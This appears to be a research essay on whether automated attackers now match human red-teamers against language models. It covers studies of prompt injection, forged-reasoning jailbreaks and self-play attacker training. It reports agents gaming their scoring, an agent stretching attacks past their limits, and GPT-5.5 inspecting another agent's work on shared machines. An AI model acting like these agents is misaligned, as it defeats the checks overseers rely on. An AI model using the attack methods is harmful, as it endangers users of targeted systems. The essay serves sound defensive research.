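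Human attackers could hold a conversation, starting with something harmless and building up to the forbidden request, whereas each automated attack had to fit in one message. A program limited to one message can't produce an attack that needs five, however many queries it can make. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of human ingenuity from the effect of being allowed to send several messages.

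The automated attacks of that period were also weak. Nasr and colleagues describe them as slow, expensive and needing a lot of tuning, and complain that researchers usually ran them on small budgets without adapting them to the defence. The 2024 study was good evidence that the defences didn't work, but it provides little evidence about how people compare with a strong automated attacker.

### Crucible: who chooses to automate?

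Users of Crucible, a public site with 30 language-model challenges, could type their attacks into a chat page or send them from a program, for which the site supplied sample code. Mulla and colleagues examined roughly 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge and found that users had automated some of the work in only 347. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

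Users chose for themselves whether to automate. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle probably knows how to program, cares about solving it and intends to make many attempts. Someone who types three prompts and leaves counts as a manual failure. The median user made 18 attempts across the site, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, about the average for the site, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. The difference in volume could therefore produce a much larger gap in success rates than the one observed, even with no difference in skill.

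The method of sorting the sessions adds to this problem. Mulla and colleagues had no record of who was running a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these and some other labels, and its strongest signal was the number of requests. Language models reviewed the doubtful sessions but disagreed considerably, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o 881. A person who gives up after five tries will almost always count as manual, which lowers the manual success rate. So will a person who succeeds on the fifth try, which shortens the manual solving time.

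Mulla and colleagues discuss another kind of self-selection, in which people are more likely to automate hard challenges because quick puzzles aren't worth writing a script for. They suggest that this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest challenges. In the overall rates, it should instead understate the benefit, since harder challenges would pull the automated success rate down, but the effect seems small. If we weight each challenge's manual success rate by the number of users who automated that challenge, the average is about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between users who attacked the same challenges. These could be differences in skill, persistence or method, but we can't separate them with this data.

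The figures for mixed approaches are easy to misread for a similar reason. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, while users who combined it with manual sessions solved 63.1%. The mixed group probably did worse because it had more of the difficult cases, not because typing by hand hurt. A user whose script works straight away has no reason to go back to typing. Mulla and colleagues still recommend the mixed approach, which may be good advice, but their success rates don't support it. Even the "purely automated" group needed people to write the scripts and decide what to vary.

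The study's main evidence for a human advantage is speed. Mulla and colleagues report that manual attackers, when they succeeded, were typically 5.2 times faster than automated ones. The medians they give, 1.5 minutes for manual attackers and 11.6 for automated ones, would make the manual attackers almost eight times faster. Either way, quick solutions to easy puzzles could explain much of the difference. They credit the speed to intuitive leaps on creative tasks, but their examples don't fit this well. Manual attackers were 6.7 times faster on a challenge that the study classes as systematic exploration, where a program should do best. They also report that automated attackers were twice as fast as manual ones on a challenge involving a hidden database table, but the detailed results list no manual solutions to it.

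### One program against a crowd

In the AgentDojo comparison from October 2025, the human entrants together broke all 29 shared scenarios and the evolutionary attacker broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any entrant succeeded, and this rule alone can give a large group of weak attackers a high score.

Suppose 100 people attack a scenario and each has a 3% chance of breaking it. If their attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at least one person succeeds about 95% of the time. A program with a 69% chance of breaking the scenario is 23 times as likely to succeed as any one person, but less likely to succeed than the group.

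Real entrants aren't fully independent, because many of them know the same tricks. If the 100 people fall into ten groups, and everyone in a group has the same idea and succeeds or fails together, the crowd makes only ten separate attempts, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A crowd is therefore more useful when its members think differently, and this variety is a human contribution. But a program can also restart from a different point. Three independent runs with a 69% chance each would succeed 97% of the time. That figure is surely too optimistic for the AgentDojo attacker, which may have failed in some scenarios however often it tried, but it shows how much the comparison depends on giving the program a single run.

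The query counts have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues find people more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the program used up to 800 to reach its 69%. But they give each participant a separate budget, so 300 people making 50 queries each would make 15,000 in total.

Individual results are more informative, although only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. By this measure, the program was already about as good as a dedicated competitor in 2025. But the sample is very small, and these three chose to attempt every scenario, so they may not have been the strongest entrants. They also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Nasr and colleagues say they would trust the comparison more if everyone had made the same number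 of attempts on each.

The two sides also had different information and incentives. The organisers hid the names of the models and didn't tell entrants whether a defence was present. When the program attacked a detector, a separate model that screens text for injections, it received the detector's confidence score, which measured its progress. People also got useful feedback, because they could watch the assistant's reasoning. But to score points, they had to get the assistant to finish the user's legitimate task as well as the attacker's, while the program only had to achieve the attacker's. The published comparison counts only the attacker's task for both sides, but people had been aiming at the harder goal. The scoring also gave people a reason to spend time shortening attacks that already worked.

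Most of these differences favoured the program, but the largest, the size of the crowd, favoured people. The comparison therefore shows only that a varied crowd found attacks that a single run of the program missed, and that the best of three persistent individuals did slightly better than the program.

### What does the 13% count?

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger advantage for the automated attacker. It tested GPT-Red, its trained attacking model, on a replica of the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

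The 13% could be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, in which case GPT-Red outperformed the whole group of people combined. It could also be the average success rate of the attacks people submitted, which would reveal little about what the best people could do. The wording of the announcement suggests the share of scenarios, but the technical paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate.

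The 84% and 13% figures are more likely to be averages than shares of scenarios broken. The original competition had 41 scenarios. Breaking 34 of them would be 83% and breaking 35 would be 85%, so 84% can't be a share of all 41. Neither can 13%, since five scenarios would be 12% and six would be 15%. Both figures could still be shares of a smaller selection. But Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. That attack more plausibly matched an average human submission than the combined efforts of several hundred people.

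If the 13% is an average over submissions, it counts people's failed attempts against them. A person who submits seven attacks that fail and an eighth that works averages 12.5%, despite having broken the scenario. GPT-Red could test an attack on the target, revise it as often as its budget allowed, and submit only the final version. Scored only on their final attack, the same person would get 100%. Human participants could also drop an attempt before submitting it, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

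Nasr and colleagues had warned nine months earlier that such averages can make human attackers look weaker than they are, because most attacks in an open competition may come from inexperienced people or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Inexperience probably matters less here, because the 50 most active participants in the original competition made about 88% of the attempts. But these averages can still be erratic. In one AgentDojo scenario, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked when the model had no defence, and 43.7% worked when it had spotlighting. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, so probably a different mix of people submitted attacks, or they reused what they had learned on the undefended version.

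GPT-Red also had better feedback. Its tool for querying the target could return the target's full sequence of actions, comments from judging models, and the probabilities the target assigned to each token. It could also write programs to generate and combine attacks, and it had trained against other models in the GPT-5 family. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test its attacks, so access to the target matters. But people had seen the target's responses too, and on average they did no better than GPT-5.5 did without seeing any.

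Another uncertainty is whether GPT-Red had to hide its attacks. In most of the original scenarios, an attack failed if the agent's final reply revealed it. OpenAI's announcement calls the test a replica but doesn't mention this rule. If OpenAI dropped the rule for GPT-Red but kept it in the human figure, GPT-Red had an easier task. In the original competition, the rule cut the human success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly in half, so without it the human figure might be about 25% instead of 13%, still far below 84%.

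None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result. GPT-Red is almost certainly much better than a typical human submission. The test probably didn't measure whether it is better than the best participants, or than all of them together, though that depends on how OpenAI calculated the 13%.

OpenAI also reran the human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. All of them failed, though the scorer wrongly marked one as a success, while GPT-Red still succeeded in somewhat under 4% of attempts. People had written their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them, whereas GPT-Red could work on the new target directly, so the result doesn't show that people can't break GPT-5.6.

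### The best human submission

In Anthropic's comparison from October 2026, people faced a much fairer standard. Between April 20 and September 11, the company ran several bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. These covered its biological weapons classifiers, the models that screen conversations to block help with such weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, an automated red-teaming system then attacked three generations of these classifiers with the same eight test questions. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied on the other.

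The machine beat even the best human submission. Comparing it with that submission removes the main objection to the GPT-Red figures, which is that weak participants lowered the human result. It also gives people the advantage of having many participants, as in the AgentDojo competition.

The result is still less overwhelming than 23 out of 24 sounds, because these are not 24 separate tests. The same eight questions recur with each generation of classifier, and an attack that works on one generation may well work on the next. The machine may also have won some of the tests against weak human results. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西 on the system, which Anthropic calls Anvil, describes one bounty in which the testers found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Any working attack would have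 beaten them on the other four.

The human effort was also smaller than it looks from the bounty's length. Anthropic contrasts the system's 24 to 48 hours with weeks to months of bounty time. In the bounty that 智东西 describes, though, the testers worked 430 hours over a little more than seven weeks, roughly the work of one and a half full-time people. That would be 54 hours per question if spread evenly. A bounty with ten times as many hours might have produced better human submissions. But a company can rerun the automated system whenever it changes a classifier, and it can't easily recruit many experts each time.

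Anthropic also compared the number of requests used in a separate test of whether attackers could get a model to leak information about its reasoning. According to 智东西, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak, and human experts needed about 102,200. Luck is a poor explanation for a gap this large, even though it heavily affects how long a first success takes. If both sides had the same small chance of success on every request, the human experts would need at least 235 times as many requests as Anvil in only about one in 236 contests. Anvil was evidently choosing better requests or learning more from the replies.

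At one request a minute, the 102,200 requests reported for the human experts in that test would take more than 1,700 hours, so the experts almost certainly had software sending requests for them. If so, people using automation lost to automation working alone. Mulla and colleagues had recommended combining human strategy with automated execution. One result can't refute that advice, and people working with Anvil might have done better than either side did alone, but adding a person to an automated search evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage.

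Anthropic's standard was whether the automated findings were more substantial than those of the bounties combined, and it judged that they were. This standard makes sense for a company looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether the automated search produced better ideas or just explored familiar ones more thoroughly, because an attack can be more severe without being more original.

### Why the result reversed

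Between October 2025 and October 2026, the published results went from a clear human win to a near-complete human loss, partly because what counted as the human side changed.

| Comparison | Human side | Human result | Automated result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | All entrants together | 100% | 69% |
| The same scenarios | Best of three people who tried them all | 75% | 69% |
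| Wallace and colleagues, 2026 | Probably the average submission | 13% | 84% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Best submission to the bounties | 0 wins, 1 tie | 23 wins, 1 tie |

The first and third rows compare a crowd's best efforts with what is probably an average, so the apparent collapse in human performance may not be real. The second and fourth rows are more comparable because both use a strong human result. They show a machine slightly behind one good competitor in 2025 and ahead of the best bounty submissions a year later. This progress is fast, but it can be explained without a sudden leap.

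The automated attackers had improved as well. In the AgentDojo attacker, an ordinary program selected past attempts and a language model only wrote variations on them. GPT-Red runs the search itself. It reads the target's response, decides what went wrong, and can switch to a new approach or write code to test many versions at once. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries. Testing attacks one after another and learning from each response, which is much closer to how a person works, was more effective than writing independent attacks and keeping the best. The gap grew with the number of queries.

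GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, matched the human average without access to the target. Access to the target improved its results considerably, and GPT-Red's additional training improved them further. In another test, which consisted of ten tasks about stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. Better general models, better use of feedback and specialised training all seem to have contributed to the automated attackers' results.

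We can't tell how much each of them contributed to the reversal, because the targets changed too. The AgentDojo scenarios paired several models with several defences, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's system attacked classifiers. Nobody ran the 2025 program on the 2026 targets or had the best AgentDojo competitors attack the same targets as GPT-Red. To measure the change properly, researchers would have to give people and programs the same scenarios, feedback, scoring rules and number of attempts, run each program several times, and report the best and typical results for both.

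In Crucible's data, which end in March 2025, users with automation already solved more challenges than users without it. Their programs carried out the users' plans, whereas GPT-Red and Anvil can do much of the planning themselves. Automation therefore already helped in 2025, and the main change by 2026 was in how much of the search still needed a person.

### Goals that nobody had to find

In all five comparisons, the goal was set in advance. The Scale AI team supplied a list of harmful requests, and each Crucible challenge specified what users had to extract. The AgentDojo organisers chose which task the attacker should make the assistant perform, Dziemian and colleagues specified the harmful action in each scenario, and Anthropic wrote the eight questions.

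Attackers can invent new methods even when someone else sets the goal. The Crucible user did this by recasting a request for a secret as a guessing game, and GPT-Red did it by learning to imitate its target's reasoning. The 2026 results are therefore relevant to the claim that people supply the new ideas, at least where an idea means a way of achieving a known result. They count against a general human advantage in finding such ideas.

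But a contest of this kind gives no credit for noticing that the list of goals is incomplete. In GPT-Red's usual set-up, somebody has already chosen which document or tool response the attacker may alter. A person who realised that the same agent was vulnerable through a different channel would score nothing. Wallace and colleagues therefore warn that their result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside it.

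## Machines that generate new attack ideas

An automated attacker could win a contest over fixed goals with a single trick that works on most targets, so the success rates of GPT-Red and Anvil don't show whether machines now invent new kinds of attack. We can learn more from how developers train such systems, and from experiments that remove the human material an attacker builds on.

### How GPT-Red trains

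GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against one another. Wallace and colleagues repeat the following round over and over:

1. The system samples a scenario, which consists of a conversation, some files and a defender. It also chooses where the attack will go, such as in a search result, and a harmful goal, such as deleting the user's files.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. It then submits a final version, and the earlier tries don't count.
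3. Automatic checks test whether a real attacker could have made this change. If not, GPT-Red scores zero.
4. The defender meets the final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, making whatever earned a reward more likely next time.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise earn its reward by refusing to do anything. The scoring still leaves loopholes. In one test, the developer's rules ban unusual symbols, and the attacker asks for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counts as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such edge cases common tricks. They are closer to reward hacking than to new ideas for attacking a model.

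In a smaller test run, the attacker's success rate rose and fell during training. The attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the success rate dropped until the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as a message claiming to cancel all earlier instructions, appeared early, and more elaborate ones appeared only later. Blocking the KataGo attacker's first exploit had also led it to a new one, but people had to notice the first exploit and write a rule against it. In self-play, the defender learns to resist new attacks automatically as it trains.

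However, OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, whose training data presumably covered most published attacks. The company then used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 products.

### One defender or many

Mode collapse occurs when an automated attacker keeps reusing the few techniques that already work. It happened often in preliminary runs with only one defender. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so once a technique beats the only opponent, training does little to push the attacker toward others. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more prone to collapse and did worse against unfamiliar models.

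Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by adding defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. A trick that beats one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to look for each defender's weaknesses. To test this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then ran the attacks that worked on each one against the other eight. Many of those attacks didn't transfer well.

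Testing attacks against a group of defenders encourages variety because the defenders differ, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand, as someone must for the grid in MAP-Elites. But people still choose the defenders, and if all of them share a weakness, one technique could beat them all.

An attack's failure to transfer is also weak evidence that it uses a different technique. An attacker could use the same idea on all nine models but tailor the wording so closely to each that every attack fails on the other models. Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading samples and give no count of techniques. They publish eight attacks that they describe as random examples, and at least three of these imitate the target's reasoning.

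### A technique with several discoverers

GPT-Red's best-known discovery is an attack that plants text imitating the target model's reasoning. This works because a modern model writes out its reasoning before it acts and treats that reasoning as its own conclusions. Wallace and colleagues note that outside researchers found the same attack at about the same time.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while forged reasoning averaged about 60%. An ordinary language model wrote each forgery in a single try.

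Ye and colleagues then investigated why the attack worked. Forgeries with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the typical style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate who the model treats as the source of a passage. By this estimate, the model treated text that sounded like reasoning as its own reasoning, even when the text was labelled as the user's. They conclude that models identify a speaker mainly by style, and that other prompt injections work for the same reason.

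OpenAI gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery, so nobody outside the company can say who found the attack first. Ye and Cui entered their attack in a public red-teaming challenge on one of OpenAI's open models, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by fellow entrant ndurner. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails*, dated October 13, 2025, mentions an award from the same challenge, so the entries must be older than that.

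Others had similar ideas about the same family of models. The project page for *Bag of Tricks* describes an attack that replaces the model's reasoning with a plan written by the attacker. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago put requests into a template of agreeable-sounding reasoning and repeated it up to 1,500 times. Planting fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red may well have found the technique independently, but some of these write-ups may have been in GPT-5.5's training data.

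If the technique wasn't in the training data, the discovery was creative at least in Boden's sense of being new to its creator. We can say no more than that for most of the people who found it. The technique was also a fairly short step from older attacks, which imitated system messages or the model's earlier replies. Once models began writing out their reasoning, an attacker could imitate that too. Several people thought of this within a short time, so evidently anyone who knew the older attacks well could have done so.

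It would be inconsistent to call this creative when Ye and Cui did it and mechanical when GPT-Red did. The clearer difference is that Ye and colleagues then explained the attack and used the explanation to predict which changes would make it fail. GPT-Red was rewarded only for success, so its training gave it no incentive to look for an explanation.

### When more attacks don't make a better defence

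Developers retrain their models on the attacks that automated tools find, so an attacker that keeps reusing one technique can also leave those models poorly defended. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool that finds more attacks provides better training material. They compared two attackers trained with reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and the attacker from *PISmith* (2026).

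Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its settings gave it twice as many attempts.

He and colleagues then retrained the model on each collection and tested each version on 40 new tasks, using three attacks that neither collection contained. When they retrained it with reinforcement learning, the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model on 47.5% of the tasks after training on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's smaller one.

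They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy correct behaviour. They also tested their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the best attack succeeded on.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
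| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first gap is larger than two tasks. The Llama rows are little help in judging the effect of collection size, because the two tools found almost the same number of attacks there (1,783 and 1,671). In the other two cases, the smaller collection produced a much better defence once and a very slightly worse one once. This is little evidence that a bigger collection does harm, but it does show that nearly 3,000 extra successes didn't guarantee a better defence.

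The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks on them had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

He et al. think that PISmith and RL-Hammer both varied their wording more than their techniques. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once its attacks begin to work. RL-Hammer can reward attacks for differing in wording or in their embeddings. Its developers found that it earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, while the underlying attack stayed the same. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a company says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, it is fair to ask how many were the same attack.

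### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE-Red earns a bonus when a working attack uses a technique it hasn't used before. To calculate the bonus, a small language model first describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm condenses the descriptions into 32 basic techniques, which attacks can combine. A larger language model then grades how completely these techniques explain a new attack, on a scale from 1 to 5.

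If E is that grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and S is 1 for an attack that works and 0 for one that doesn't, the bonus is

S × (1 − E).

An old attack in new words gets a grade of 5, so E is 1 and the bonus is zero. A working attack with a grade of 2 has an E of 0.25 and gets a bonus of 0.75. A failed attack gets nothing, so the attacker can't get the bonus by writing nonsense. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the list from the old material and the attacks that the previous list explained poorly. A new technique therefore soon stops earning the bonus, and the attacker can't regain it by returning to an earlier technique.

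PIPETTE-Red found 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four cases. But it trained on twelve tasks per step, compared with four for the others, which could have increased variety even without any bonus. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools differed in sampling and collection size, and don't claim that low variety is the only cause of a weak defence.

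What counts as a technique also depends on language models. Qwen3-1.7B describes and names the techniques, and Qwen3-14B grades the attacks. Nobody has compared the grades with human judgements. People still chose the list's length of 32 entries, after trying 16 and 64, and wrote the instructions for the models to ignore surface wording. The hijacking results are the more convincing evidence because they don't depend on the labels being right.

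*AutoPI* (2026) takes its techniques from an existing classification with six broad classes. The paper also reports that the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 earns rewards for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. People can check a fixed classification more easily, but it omits any attack that fits none of its classes.

PIPETTE's list can adapt, but it measures novelty only against the attacker's own past, so the attacker could earn a large bonus by rediscovering a trick that people posted on Reddit in 2022. He et al. measured progress by how well the list explained ChatInject, a published family of attacks that the tool had not seen. The average value of E on these attacks reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE-Red on Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20. The bonus therefore seems to help an attacker cover more known techniques. The experiment didn't address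 whether it also leads to techniques that nobody has seen.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, a coding agent tries to improve on a library of published attack algorithms. The main run produced 124 versions. Most only changed the settings of an earlier version, and 46 of these were versions of the design that eventually won. That design combined two variants of one published method and added a component from another.

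Recombining methods achieved much more than adjusting settings alone. The researchers also gave 25 of the published algorithms to a standard tuning program, with 100 trials for each. The agent's best algorithm had roughly a tenth of the error of the best tuned one.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both did far worse when they started from a single published algorithm instead of the library. GPT-5.5's best remaining error rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still relied on published work. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a small model it required, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of its starting algorithm.

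A second test targeted a model that screens requests for safety. In two separate runs, Opus 4.6 produced very different algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80% of new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. In the main test, by contrast, Opus 4.6 and another company's model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea. *Claudini* suggests that this idea may be a local optimum, so two agents can converge on an idea even when a better one exists.

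The agents also looked for ways around the task. When Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements late in one run, it began to lengthen the attack beyond its limit and search for lucky random starting points. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a second agent was using the same computers, inspected that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

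In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recombination from invention. Their agent started with 47 published jailbreak methods, written as working programs. It revised each one, combined 15 pairs, and proposed 10 new methods without an assigned starting point. The revisions raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%, and the new methods averaged 83.2%.

The average for revisions includes every weak method in the original library, which probably makes the new methods look better than they are. Ma and colleagues tested the three best combinations and the three best new methods on new requests and additional models. The combinations succeeded in 82% to 87% of cases, and the new methods in 69% to 75%. The new methods often shared mechanisms with the other methods. The agent could see the whole library while it worked, so "new" mainly means that it wasn't told which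 method to start from.

A smaller test measured how much the library contributed. With ten tries at each of 20 requests, a Kimi agent succeeded on 25% of the requests without a library, 50% with the 47 published human methods, and 75% when the machine-made methods were added. Each set of methods raised the total by five requests.

### Keeping a reason for each attack

Most automated attackers store the attacks that worked but not why they worked. If a stored attack later fails, nobody can tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack didn't fit the new situation. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents write down why attacks worked and test those explanations.

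One agent first states a hypothesis, which must name a weakness, the condition under which it appears, and an observation that would disprove the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that a target will make a restricted change for anyone who claims to own a file, provided it doesn't check the claim. If the record shows that the target did check, the hypothesis is wrong. A second agent then designs an attack, and a third compares the outcome with the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis comes first, the agents can't make up an explanation to fit a success.

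An explanation needs at least three confirmations, one of them from an attack that succeeded. It also has to meet the condition

(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations in three tests give 0.8, which is enough, but three in five give only 0.57.

Mao and colleagues ran this process on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with three models and three sets of test scenarios. They collected 117 explanations in eight families. One describes how a series of individually harmless edits can together remove a security check. The agents then had one attempt at each new case, with no feedback, and succeeded on 47.0%. The best of five other automated methods succeeded on 32.8%.

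The improvement over existing attacks was smaller. The makers of the three test sets had published their own attacks, and Mao and colleagues' figures for these average about 37%, higher than for any of the five automated methods. On one set, DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than the new system. The published attacks had an advantage, though, because they were prepared for these cases.

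Every ten rounds, a critic agent checked the explanations for gaps and signs of reward hacking. Removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search (72.5% instead of 74.0%) but lowered success on new cases by 17.8 percentage points. As with PIPETTE, the number of successes during a search poorly predicted how useful the results would be later.

Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the agents, by removing the conditions that caused each weakness. This lowered the attack success rate on one set of scenarios by 41 percentage points, about 14 points more than the best general defence did. A language model judges whether a test confirms an explanation, and it may confirm too many. The repairs are stronger evidence than these judgements that many of the explanations are right, since removing the wrong cause would seldom stop an attack.

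The human Go expert worked out the general idea behind the attacking program's games, and *Agent Hacks Agents* automates part of that work. Its explanations are narrower than the theory Ye and colleagues proposed, but other agents can act on them.

### Invention or recombination?

The strongest evidence for recombination comes from experiments that removed the human material. The agents in *Claudini* and *RedDarwin* did much worse without a library of published methods. *Agent Hacks Agents* also used human examples, giving its attackers samples from a public prompt-injection competition whenever they had to plant text for the target to read. Developers seem to find such material hard to replace. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that attackers that invent strategies by trial and error tend to find a narrow range of successful attacks. Researchers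 at the bank Capital One therefore kept crowdsourced human tactics in their system and worked on choosing better combinations.

We can't remove the human material from GPT-Red in the same way, because it is part of the model. Its published attacks contain many familiar elements. When OpenAI let it attack a vending machine run by an AI agent, it forged data to make its message seem to come from an administrator and cut a price to 50 cents. Impersonating an authority was already a standard trick in 2022. In another test it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities, a method programmers have long used.

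But if using known parts rules out invention, very few human attackers have invented anything either. Nearly all the published algorithms in *Claudini*'s library descend from one method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Forged reasoning extends older kinds of imitation, and the most widely reused template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition resembles the imaginary computer that an attacker described in 2022. Nobody has measured how well people do without knowing existing attacks, but someone who had never heard of a jailbreak would presumably also do much worse.

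The library experiments therefore show that machines depend on earlier work, as human attackers do, but not that machines can't add to it. The KataGo attacker learned from games rather than from a collection of human attacks, and it found a weakness that no person was known to have exploited. *Claudini*'s agents added a few ideas of their own for getting a stuck search moving again. Recombining existing ideas can also produce something that people had failed to find, as it did when the agents' algorithms beat every published one.

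GPT-Red's forged reasoning seems to meet this reference's definition of a framing shift. An attacker trying to persuade the target will seldom write text that poses as the target's own thoughts, but such attacks become easy to produce once the attacker sees the task as writing those thoughts. GPT-Red rarely produced them early in training and did so reliably later, so the shift apparently happened during training, without a person suggesting it.

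Machines may still need much more effort than people to find such an idea. GPT-Red found it during the largest documented safety training run, while Ye and Cui found it as a team of two in a public challenge. However, that challenge drew more than 600 submissions, so their success was part of a large human search, and the comparison should include the effort behind all the other entries.

A cleaner test would give the newer target, without hints, to a model whose training data ends before a technique became known. If the model found the technique, copying could not explain the result. The same experiment could record how many attempts the model needed, which would be a more informative measure of machine invention than another comparison of success rates.

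## Choosing what to attack and judging what was found

A program that invents its own attack techniques still needs a target, a definition of harm and a way to tell whether an attack worked. If only people can supply these, even a very inventive program depends on human thinking before and after the search.

### What people settled before GPT-Red started

OpenAI already had a large collection of tasks for teaching its models to browse the web, read email, call software functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turned many of these into attack scenarios. They paused the defending model partway through a task, let GPT-Red rewrite something the defender was about to read, such as an email or a web page, and let the defender continue. They didn't have to write new user requests and files for every scenario, and more scenarios can be made whenever OpenAI adds tasks for its ordinary models.

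People set the limits for these conversions. They restricted what GPT-Red could alter and usually showed it the user's latest message and the text it was replacing. They also chose what kinds of goals to give it, such as stealing simulated private data or running untrusted code.

Some rules keep the contest fair. For example, when GPT-Red replaced an image, the new image still had to contain the facts needed for the user's task, because the defender is rewarded partly for finishing it. But every limit excludes some attacks. An attacker that can alter only one tool response will never find an attack that splits its instructions between an email and a calendar entry. A few human decisions therefore shaped a very large number of generated attacks, although the experiment didn't test whether a model could have made those decisions.

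### Scenarios without human examples

Language models can fill in more of the detail. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a method that starts with a goal, such as producing malware. A language model then lists 100 specific examples of the goal, along with ways to disguise the request, and a template combines the two lists into instructions for the attacker.

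Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used no human examples in *SIGMA*. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, a list of 12 subject areas, three threat models (here, sources of bad behaviour) and a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. The model wrote contrasting descriptions of good and bad behaviour for each threat, built situations around them, and threw out the unsuitable or repetitive ones, leaving 935 scenarios.

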